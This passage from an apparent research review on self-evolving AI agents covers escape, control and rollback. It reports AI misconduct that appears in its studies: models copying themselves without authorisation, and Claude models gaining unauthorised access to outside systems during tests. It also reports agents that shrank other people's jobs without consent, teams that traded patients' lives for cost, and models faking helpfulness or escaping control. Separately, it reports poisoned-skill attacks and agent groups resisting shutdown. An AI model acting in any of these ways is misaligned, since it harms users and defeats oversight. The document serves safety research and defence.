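The reply to Boudry cites two studies of autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. In one, systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Copying is therefore no longer just theoretical, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet a result of evolution. Making a copy also doesn't show that the copy could find enough computing power, avoid removal and produce descendants of its own. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show this either, because the agents involved were running in OpenAI's own tests.

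Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, either by accident or because someone releases them, and he concedes that removing them all would probably be very hard. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the others.

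The history of computer viruses is only partly reassuring because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, most viruses don't mutate. A program that could redesign itself after each defeat could be harder to stop. But an agent bred to serve people may be poorly equipped to survive without them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic species that return to the wild, finds that domestication can make survival there harder, but that wild populations still become established.

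A population of escaped agents would last only if its reproduction number, the average number of new copies each agent makes, stayed at one or above. Researchers could test this on an isolated network with active defenders. The danger would be much more immediate if the population survived repeated removals without human help and later generations were harder to remove than the first. Boudry's optimism would be better founded if ordinary defences eliminated the population every time, even when the agents ran on capable models.

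### When helpful behaviour lasts

Lo and Zhao's mathematical model helps connect these disputes. It treats each AI system as belonging to a lineage whose members share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. Each member either spends some of its resources on helping people or uses them all to copy itself. Helping slows its growth in normal times but works like insurance, because people may be more willing to restore it after a failure. Benefiting humanity in general doesn't give the lineage this advantage, because its unhelpful rivals benefit too.

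If restoration is the only reward, the share of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, c is the share of its resources that a member gives up by helping, and h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it. People restore a helpful member with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The formula applies when s is above one half, and f can't go below 0 or above 1. The table uses p = 5% and c = 10%.

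| How accurately people choose whom to restore (s) | Ability to restore itself (h) | Helpful share (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 8% |

With these values, people must choose correctly more than about 74% of the time for any helpful behaviour to last, even if the lineage can't restore itself. Once it can restore itself a little over half as well as people can, even perfect choices can't make helpful behaviour last. This partly supports Boudry, because human choices can favour helpfulness, but it also supports Müller and colleagues' concern that this effect could disappear as AI becomes more independent.

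The protection can weaken even if the technology stays the same. A growing AI population may strain people's limited capacity to restore it. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Selection may also favour a share of helpful AI that is too small to prevent harm. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, people reached lasting growth within ten human generations in only 52%. Outcomes varied because failures happened at different times. In the model, however, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive humanity to extinction, because it would lose the help it needs.

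Harsher penalties don't always help. In another example from Lo and Zhao, people block a share of the copies of any system they judge unhelpful, and 10% of their judgements are wrong. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping control by 20%. Genuinely helpful systems do best only if the penalty blocks between about 12% and 56% of copies. Below that range, openly unhelpful systems do better. Above it, systems that fake helpfulness do better, because helpful ones lose too many copies to mistaken penalties. By the same formula, cutting the error rate to 2% would remove the upper limit, so in this example more accurate judgements would help more than harsher penalties.

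The effects of human control may also be temporary. If being helpful reduces a system's growth by 5% and people stop rewarding helpfulness, the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful systems falls by about 92% in 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao count 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, so this could take a few decades or less.

Lo and Zhao caution that these thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model simplifies how AI behaves and how it affects people, and the model's main quantities are hard to estimate. Companies could still begin to measure some of these quantities. After a failure that affects several agents, a company could record which agents it restored, how those agents had behaved before the failure, and whether any agents had recovered without help.

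## Testing whether an unwanted change can be withdrawn

People keep control of evolving agents partly by undoing unwanted changes, but blocking a bad action doesn't undo the change that caused it. Suppose a spending limit blocks an unjustified refund. The note that led the agent to offer the refund is still in its memory, so the agent may later offer a smaller refund that the limit allows. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between blocking an action, repairing the item that caused it, and repairing everything agents have derived from that item.

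Recovery is also harder to prove than failure. One unjustified refund shows that an agent has a fault. To show that the fault has gone, a tester has to rule it out wherever the change could act again, including in other agents, later sessions and skills that nobody has used yet. The same asymmetry appears in the statistics. If a change returns in one test network, the repair has failed. If it stays away in n networks, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of return is below r only when

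(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

That takes 29 clean networks for a rate of 10%, and 299 for a rate of 1%.

Deleting the original item is often not enough to withdraw an unwanted change. Chen and colleagues describe the SkillJack study, in which 80% of attacks carried by skills still worked after the researchers deleted the source records. In another study they describe, EVOMAL, eight planted malicious skills led agents to write 31 to 64 new ones, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues found that all 40 harmful changes they planted in one self-evolving framework persisted, and that its security scanner stopped only one.

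### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

A lineage record shows where each saved item came from and what agents have made from it. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a working example in which each skill file lists its version, its parent version and the task records it came from, and named snapshots show which versions were active together. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the evaluator's results, who authorised the change, when it took effect and which version to return to. The lineage record should be stored where the agent can't write to it. In a network, it must also show which agents took each item.

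Suppose agent 1 saves a false note that the courier pays for all late parcels. It uses this note to write a skill that refunds the customer and bills the courier. Twelve other agents copy the skill, and five of them base new skills on it, such as one for damaged parcels.

| Item | Held by | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Note N | Agent 1 | A conversation with a customer |
| Skill S | Agent 1 | N |
| Copies C1 to C12 | Agents 2 to 13 | S |
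| New skills D1 to D5 | Agents 2 to 6 | C1 to C5 |

If the owner deletes only the note (N), 18 carriers remain: the original skill (S), its 12 copies and the five new skills. To find them, a program looks up everything made from N, then everything made from those results, and so on until it finds nothing more. It finds S first, then the 12 copies, then the five new skills. A search for the note's wording could miss the new skills, because they may express the same mistake differently.

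One missing link can hide several carriers. If nobody recorded that C3 came from S, the program misses both C3 and D3. If the link from N to S is missing, it finds nothing. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a repair method that relies on such links. With complete records, no affected items stayed in use, but with 1% of the links removed, 17.7% did. Long chains help explain the difference, since a chain of 20 links, each with a 99% chance of being intact, is complete only 82% of the time.

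It can be hard to decide what counts as a source. An agent may have 30 notes in its context when it writes a skill, but use only two. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats every skill in the context as a source. This is cautious, but before long almost every new skill is recorded as a descendant of almost every old one. MemoRepair links an item only to the ones that helped produce it, which spares more unaffected items but misses any influence that nobody noticed. An owner could record both kinds of link, quarantine all the possible descendants, and delete only those found to depend on the false note. One way to check is to have the agent write the skill again without the note.

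*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out two further problems. Summaries can destroy lineage by merging many notes into one text. A log that nobody can alter preserves the evidence, but also personal data that someone may have a right to erase. One solution is to log only item numbers, links and hashes, so that the owner can delete the text and still trace its descendants.

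An owner can find a carrier without having the power to remove it. If agents 8 to 13 belong to other companies, the owner of agent 1 can only ask those companies to act. Chen and colleagues suggest distinguishing in such cases between who received the notice, who confirmed disabling the item, and where a test showed that its influence had gone.

### What each repair costs

Each component of an agent needs its own repair, and each repair can remove useful learning along with the fault.

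| Component | Repair | Useful learning lost | What could bring the change back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Delete the note | Anything true in the same note | Summaries, search indexes, cached prompts |
| Tools | Revoke the skill | A working procedure, and any skills that call it | Transcripts and old files |
| Workflow | Restore an earlier version | Every improvement since then | Notes that recommend the removed steps |
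| Model | Reload earlier weights | All training since then | New training on the same conversations |

The first step is usually quarantine, which makes an item unavailable without destroying it. Chen and colleagues advise quarantining an item and recording its lineage before deleting anything, because deleting too soon can erase the evidence of what happened. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a skill store, Zep Agent Skills, that does part of this automatically. When a person deletes a source record, the software immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable and schedules a repair.

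MemoRepair also withdraws every affected item first. It then tries to rebuild the items from sound sources and returns only those that pass its checks. Skipping the withdrawal roughly halved the repair time, but left every affected item in use until the repair was finished. Zhao and colleagues also tested six ordinary memory systems, which left 69.8–94.3% of affected items usable after someone deleted, corrected or replaced their source. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design because it withdraws everything it can trace.

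It restored a larger share of the items it considered for repair after a correction than after a deletion, because a correction gave the agent a sound replacement to build on. In a test of tool use, it restored 45.1% after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. In a test of long-term memory, the shares were 33.1% and 5.1%, respectively. The owner in the courier example would therefore probably save more useful work by correcting the note to say which parcels the courier pays for than by deleting it.

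A revoked skill can return if an agent finds enough traces of it to rebuild it. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed skills from a registry but left traces in archives, transcripts and memory. With no defence, the skill came back in all 88 test cases. The researchers had designed the cases to make this possible, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. A defence that erased known traces and watched for attempts to save or run a rebuilt skill reduced this to 10 cases. Under a more aggressive version, only 18.8% of harmless tasks that resembled rebuilding a skill succeeded, compared with 84.4% without a defence.

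Shang and colleagues tested rollback on an agent that wrote new skills over five rounds of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50% as the collection grew to 179 skills. Removing the eight skills they had identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered 6.7 points in total. In one case, two skills, on merging and rebasing, were derived from a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git. Deleting the faulty skill left those two in place, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

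Shang and colleagues overstate this damage by calling it irreversible. The model's weights never changed, so restoring the full set of 105 skills from round three should restore that round's performance, though the agent would lose everything it had learned since. Some of the drop may also be luck, because round three was the best of five and each round had only 50 tasks. A recovery of 1.7 points is less than one task. Still, the trial is good evidence for testing skills before an agent uses them. When the researchers did this, the success rate reached 72% with only 37 skills.

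Restoring a snapshot is simple if someone notices the problem. *MemSkill* (2026) does it automatically, saving its collection of skills after each round and returning to the best version when performance falls. This would not have helped with the refund agent, because its ratings went up as its behaviour got worse. A drop in a safety score would have to trigger the rollback too.

A snapshot must also cover more than the agent's code. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* stresses that a rollback has to restore memory and policy too. If the owner restores a workflow with a payment check but doesn't remove a note in the agent's memory telling it not to keep asking, the agent may still try to avoid the check.

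Changes to the model are the hardest to undo selectively. Lin and colleagues note that a change to the weights can't be reversed precisely, unlike a change to text. Reloading an earlier copy of the model removes the change but also discards all later training. The alternative is unlearning, or training the model further to suppress particular material. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned from tool-use records, some of which were no longer valid.

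| Repair | Actions that used invalid information | Invalid material suppressed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Stored files only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Unlearning only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Neither repair could replace the other. Retraining the model without the invalid material suppressed 91.8% of it but took 8.4 times as much computation as the unlearning method. Because even retraining did not suppress all of the material, a tester should compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the material rather than expect a perfect result.

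Rolling back an agent cannot recover money it has already paid out, and a careless rollback can cause a second payment. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored from a snapshot may repeat a request in slightly different words. A payment service can process this as a new request. The software therefore needs to keep a record, outside the snapshot, of completed actions that the agent must not repeat.

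### The withdrawal drill

Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent's software will recover well and should try it out before release. Chen and colleagues propose a test cycle that continues after the repair, and a harmless change makes it safe to run as a drill:

1. The tester plants a labelled rule in one agent, such as the "heron check" for postcodes described earlier.
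2. The network runs until other agents have copied the rule and written new material from it.
3. The people responsible for repairs receive one symptom, such as a transcript in which an agent uses the rule. They have to find and withdraw the rest with their usual records and tools, and list anything they can't reach.
4. The tester checks every agent immediately.
5. The agents resume learning for a number of updates fixed in advance, and the tester checks them again.

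Some networks should keep the rule and others should never receive it. In this made-up example, each network has 50 agents, and the table gives the average number that use the label.

| Network | Day 30, before withdrawal | Day 31, after withdrawal | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule planted and withdrawn | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Rule planted and left in place | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Rule never planted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

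On day 31 the withdrawal looks complete, but by day 60 three agents are using the label again. Agents in the third group never invented the label, so at least one carrier must have survived. The tester should also count agents that follow the rule without using the label. If the first group has clearly more of these than the third, unlabelled copies have probably survived as well.

The tester also needs an independent list of carriers, made, for example, by comparing snapshots of every machine. If the repair team finds 16 of 18 carriers and removes all 16, its records will show complete success even though it removed only 89% of the carriers. The two it missed may be enough to restart the spread.

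### How the drill can pass falsely

Checking too early is the most obvious way to get a false pass, but there are others:

- The rule was already dying out. Only the networks that kept it can show this.
- An agent was switched off during the withdrawal, or someone later restores a backup that contains the rule. The drill should include both events.
- The tester asks about the rule only in its original words. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly forgotten information resurfaced when questions used another name for it or approached it indirectly.
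- The check on repaired items is too shallow. In the MemoRepair trials, a check of format alone had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and a check of task performance alone had one of 29.8%.
- The evaluator changed during the drill.
- The repair team left a note telling agents not to use the heron check. The note suppresses the rule for now, but it also preserves it, and a later summary might leave out the word "not".

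A network can also pass this test because it has lost useful learning, so the tester should measure its performance on ordinary tasks before and after the withdrawal. Chen and colleagues report that SafeEvolve, a method that narrows or retires risky skills, reduced the rate of harmful behaviour carried into fresh sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also reduced success on useful tasks in those sessions from 53.3% to 40.7%. The loss in task success was only 0.4 points when measured while the agents were still learning.

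The planted rule may also be easier to remove than a real fault. A meaningless label brings an agent no reward, whereas refunds brought five-star ratings. Even if the owner removed every copy of the refund lesson, agents could learn it again from the same ratings. Some drills should therefore plant a harmless rule that raises the agents' scores and leave the scoring unchanged. Suppose the rule returns without its label, and agents in networks that never had it discover it just as often. Then the withdrawal worked, but the owner still has to change the feedback.

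## Deciding what evidence is enough for deployment at scale

Passing a withdrawal drill shows that an owner can undo a change. The owner still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to release, and good results from testing one agent aren't enough to show that. Agents that pass tests individually may fail when they run together, and a practical number of tests will miss rare failures that will happen often once millions of people use the agent.

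### Agents that pass alone and fail together

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

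No program could both catch enough cases and keep costs low enough, so the agents had to choose between the two. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 people to catch enough of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

The teams chose to save money more often. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. The models ranked differently in another task, where agents built a news recommender and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A tester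 therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a single agent's score, or even from the team's score on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over all five models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points on the sepsis task, but by only 4 points once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

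The researchers also changed how the teams worked, which is a better test of the explanation. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, helped more. The most reliable fix combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task.

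The agents in these tasks at least worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people but had to share something, such as a budget. In 77 scenarios, it compared one agent acting for everyone with a group of agents that each served one person and could communicate. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

| What people shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
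|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI models | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing code before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar, with patient details arriving in pieces | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent acting for everyone honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

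The causes differed between settings. In groups sharing a budget, a smaller share of agents acted as the group grew. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that share fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a tester who looked only at the group's total would have missed the problem or even rewarded it. The personal assistants often placed an order before reading a message that had already arrived.

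A fix that works in one setting may not help much in another. Adding a lead agent improved the use of the shared budget, but among the personal assistants, allowing only a lead to place the order rescued 47.4% of failed Opus 5 runs, while repeating those runs without changes rescued 45.5%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1%. In the clinic, extra instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

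Groups can behave differently even when their members' individual choices look the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. For two of the models, the outcome depended on whether the agents in a group had received the same random number or different ones, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. If each agent chooses service A half the time, nine agents might split five to four, or they might all choose A together and overload it. Testing one agent at a time would give the same result in both cases.

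None of these agents learned between runs, so it is unclear whether experience would narrow the gaps or widen them. Finding out would take a lot of computation. Running 74 of the scenarios by Paliskara and colleagues once, with a separate Opus 5 agent for each person, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Running them twenty times would take 68 billion, and a study of evolving agents would need another 68 billion at every checkpoint.

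### What a clean test record leaves open

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate r is below roughly

r = 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. It follows from the formula used earlier for withdrawal drills, (1 − r)^n = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, a failure rate of 0.1% is still possible. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to establish that. To be confident of no more than one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million clean runs.

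The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, that the runs are independent and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half the failures, the possible rate doubles to 0.2%. Independence is especially hard to assume in a network, because one bad skill can cause thousands of agents to fail on the same day.

Every change to the agent restarts the count of tests passed without a failure. Suppose a tester runs 300 tests on each of ten successive versions and sees no failures. The 3,000 runs support a claim that the average failure rate of the ten versions is below 0.1%. For the newest version, which customers will use, the 300 runs support only a claim that the rate is below 1%. An agent that saves a lesson after every few tasks may never stay the same long enough for a useful test.

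The measured rate of a rare failure can depend heavily on which runs are counted. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The larger scan included many tasks that gave a model little chance of causing such an incident, so the lower rate is a poor guide to the risk in the next cybersecurity test.

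Testing can therefore support claims about common failures, but rare, serious failures require limits on the damage they can do. If each wrong refund can cost at most $50, 100,000 wrong refunds in a day could cost up to $5 million. A daily limit on total refunds from all agents, enforced by software they can't edit, would reduce that loss even if nobody knows the failure rate.

### A research programme in order of need

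An owner can't run every study before release, so the table puts the studies from earlier sections in a sensible order. No accepted standard exists, so the sizes are starting points based on those studies and calculations.

| Study and question | Design and size | Who can run it | Result that should delay deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventory:** what can the agent change? | Five copies work for two weeks, with snapshots before and after | The owner; the model's developer for weights | A lasting change remains unexplained, or the agent can alter its evaluator |
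| **Withdrawal:** can people undo a change? | A harmless rule planted and withdrawn in 29 networks, plus comparison networks | The owner and the platform together | The rule returns in any network |
| **Drift:** does ordinary work make the agent less safe? | Ten evolving copies and one frozen copy, each with 280 tests at three checkpoints | The owner; the developer if weights change | The results can't rule out a failure rate above the agreed limit |
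| **Groups:** do agents that pass alone fail together? | A single agent, a team and a team with a safety lead, with 30 runs of each per task | The owner, or the platform if agents have different owners | The team is clearly less safe than the single agent |
| **Spread:** how far does a change travel? | Ten networks of 50 agents in each of three comparison groups | The platform | The reproduction number could be one or more, and people can't stop the spread in time |
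| **Selection:** does replacing agents favour unsafe ones? | Ten populations of 20 agents under each copying rule, for 25 rounds | Whoever decides which agents to copy | Unsafe behaviour rises more than with randomly chosen parents |

The inventory comes first because the other studies can miss a component that nobody has listed. Withdrawal comes before drift because an owner who can reliably undo changes can tolerate missing some of them. For an agent whose mistakes can't be reversed, such as one that controls medical equipment, drift and group tests should instead come right after the inventory. An agent that can retrain a model shared by other services also needs a drift test on each of those services.

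The study of selection comes last because selection takes many rounds of copying to have much effect, but the owner has to start keeping records for it on the first day. Experiments to find the cause of a decline can wait until one of the other studies shows one.

The drift study needs 11 × 280 × 3 = 9,240 test runs. At each checkpoint, 280 tests per copy are enough to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 5%. With ten evolving copies, the chance of missing a decline that affects 30% of copies is about 3%.

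The owner should set the highest failure rate it will accept before seeing any results. Suppose that limit is 2%, and the evolved agent fails 3 of 280 tests, or 1.1%. By Wilson's formula, the true rate could be as high as 3.1%, so the agent hasn't yet passed. If it fails 12 of 1,120 tests, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound falls to 1.9%, so it passes. An owner that asks only whether the agent has become significantly worse can pass almost any agent by running a small study.

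### Where the published agendas disagree

The Cooperative AI Foundation puts more weight on understanding whole populations. Its agenda on agent networks covers how the traits of single agents shape a group's behaviour and whether populations have sudden tipping points. The foundation also seeks a workable definition of a "collective agent", a group with goals or abilities that its members lack. Proposed tests include checking whether groups coordinate to resist shutdown or divide a harmful task so that no single agent's safety filter detects it.

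This builds on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report that Lewis Hammond and colleagues published for the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025. They sort failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list risk factors including network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics. The Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, another page of research priorities, adds failures that many agents share because they learned from each other's data.

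*Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents*, a review from August 2026, starts with the individual change instead. It suggests a cycle in which people or software propose a change, evaluate it, authorise it, deploy it, monitor the consequences, and then keep it or roll it back. Its main principle is to separate learning from authority, so an agent may learn a new skill in isolation without gaining permission to use it on real systems. It lists groups of agents as one of eight open problems. The review contains no experiments and describes itself as a research draft, so it offers a reasonable plan but no evidence that the cycle works.

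The two approaches imply different ways to spend a limited budget. Controls on individual changes are useful even before anyone understands how populations behave, which is a good reason to build them first. But they can't replace group tests, because each coder in the sepsis teams could have passed every check on its own part of the program while the whole program missed patients.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) combines both concerns. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and lists ten principles for managing agents, including testing before deployment, stability among multiple agents and the ability to interrupt agents. According to the report, practices for groups of agents are less mature than some of the others. A company can therefore follow the list and still have little evidence about its network.

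### Staged release, limits and retesting

In a staged release, a company gives the agent to a small share of its users and expands only if the results are good. This can provide far more evidence than laboratory tests. If the agent handled 1% of 100 million daily runs, three days without a failure would give 3 million clean runs. By the rule of three, the failure rate would then be below one in a million, which is fewer than 100 failures a day at full scale.

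The first users bear the risk of this experiment. Its result holds only if the company would notice the failures and the agents stay the same. A small release can also hide network effects. If agents adopt a habit only after many of their contacts have, the habit may never spread when the new version runs on 1% of agents, scattered among unchanged ones. The company should include some complete networks, in which all the agents that normally work together have the new version. It should also wait long enough for agents to reuse what they have saved.

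Another safeguard is to limit which components may change. A company might let an agent update its memory but not its weights, its evaluator or its permissions. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* argues that an agent may request wider permissions but should not be able to grant them to itself. The agent must not be able to alter the software that enforces these limits.

Such limits have drawbacks. A customer-service agent that can't learn will give outdated answers when products change. In several experiments, memory alone made agents unsafe, so freezing the weights may remove much of the benefit of learning but only part of the danger. Requiring a person to approve each change helps only while that person has time to read the requests. If an agent proposes hundreds of changes a day, the person can start approving them out of habit. A company could instead approve low-risk changes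 automatically and have people review new code, wider permissions and changes that spread to other agents.

The company also has to decide when to test again. Triggers should include a new model, a tool that runs code, wider permissions, a connection to another network and any change to the evaluator. A change in one agent should also trigger tests of the agents that copy from it. But an agent can change a lot through small updates without setting off any of these triggers, so the company should also retest after a fixed number of updates.

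A company that retests its agent often may never finish testing. If a full test takes two days and the agent changes every hour, the result will always describe an old version. The company can run a short test on every change and a full test each week, keeping the agent at its last approved version if it fails a test. If the agent changes too fast even for weekly tests to show whether it is safe, the company should slow the changes down.

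### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act comes closest to dealing with systems that change after release. Under Article 43, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later operation.

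This exception suits a system whose changes are predictable. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes its own skills, because the provider can describe the learning process in advance but not the skills it will produce. The refund agent would probably fall outside these requirements, since ordinary customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

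Company safety reports have usually judged a model by its behaviour before release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this misses models that acquire dangerous goals only during use. Such goals could spread to other copies of the model through shared code, memory files or altered system prompts. According to the article, this is unlikely with current models, but the risk will probably grow. When it was published, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos had discussed this danger for a particular release, and that report's overall risk assessment didn't mention it. The article recommends that companies treat such spread as a separate risk and assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use.

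Companies can also change their own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Calvin also objects that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding rules for models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful in a young field, but it means outsiders can't rely on a company's current framework to know what it will do after a future test.

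The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Approving a model is not enough by itself for self-evolving agents, because the model can acquire a harmful memory after it is approved. Liability could still apply to what the agent does later, but only after someone has been harmed.

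### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

Reviews by METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, show how an outsider can judge a company's case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those with goals or behaviour their developers did not intend, was low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document. The report's case had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

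Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

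The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If an agent is considered safe because it can't write working attack code, that argument fails once it learns to, whereas an effective limit on its network access might still protect people. Reviewers of a self-evolving agent should therefore ask which future change would undermine each part of the safety case, and require retesting when it happens. They can also plant a known fault to test whether the company's methods detect it.

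Earlier, in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from a model automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its conclusion about the risk partly on its own later tests of the model.

A review also deserves more weight when the reviewer can see more of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. For a later assessment, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for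 automated research. Readers can't fully check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' claims are often too vague to confirm or disprove. Publication would also help readers tell a careful reviewer from a lenient one. However, self-evolving agents might find the published tests and learn to pass them. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the test questions private but publishing how many tests it ran, which version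 of the agent it tested, how many times the agent failed and how much it has changed since.
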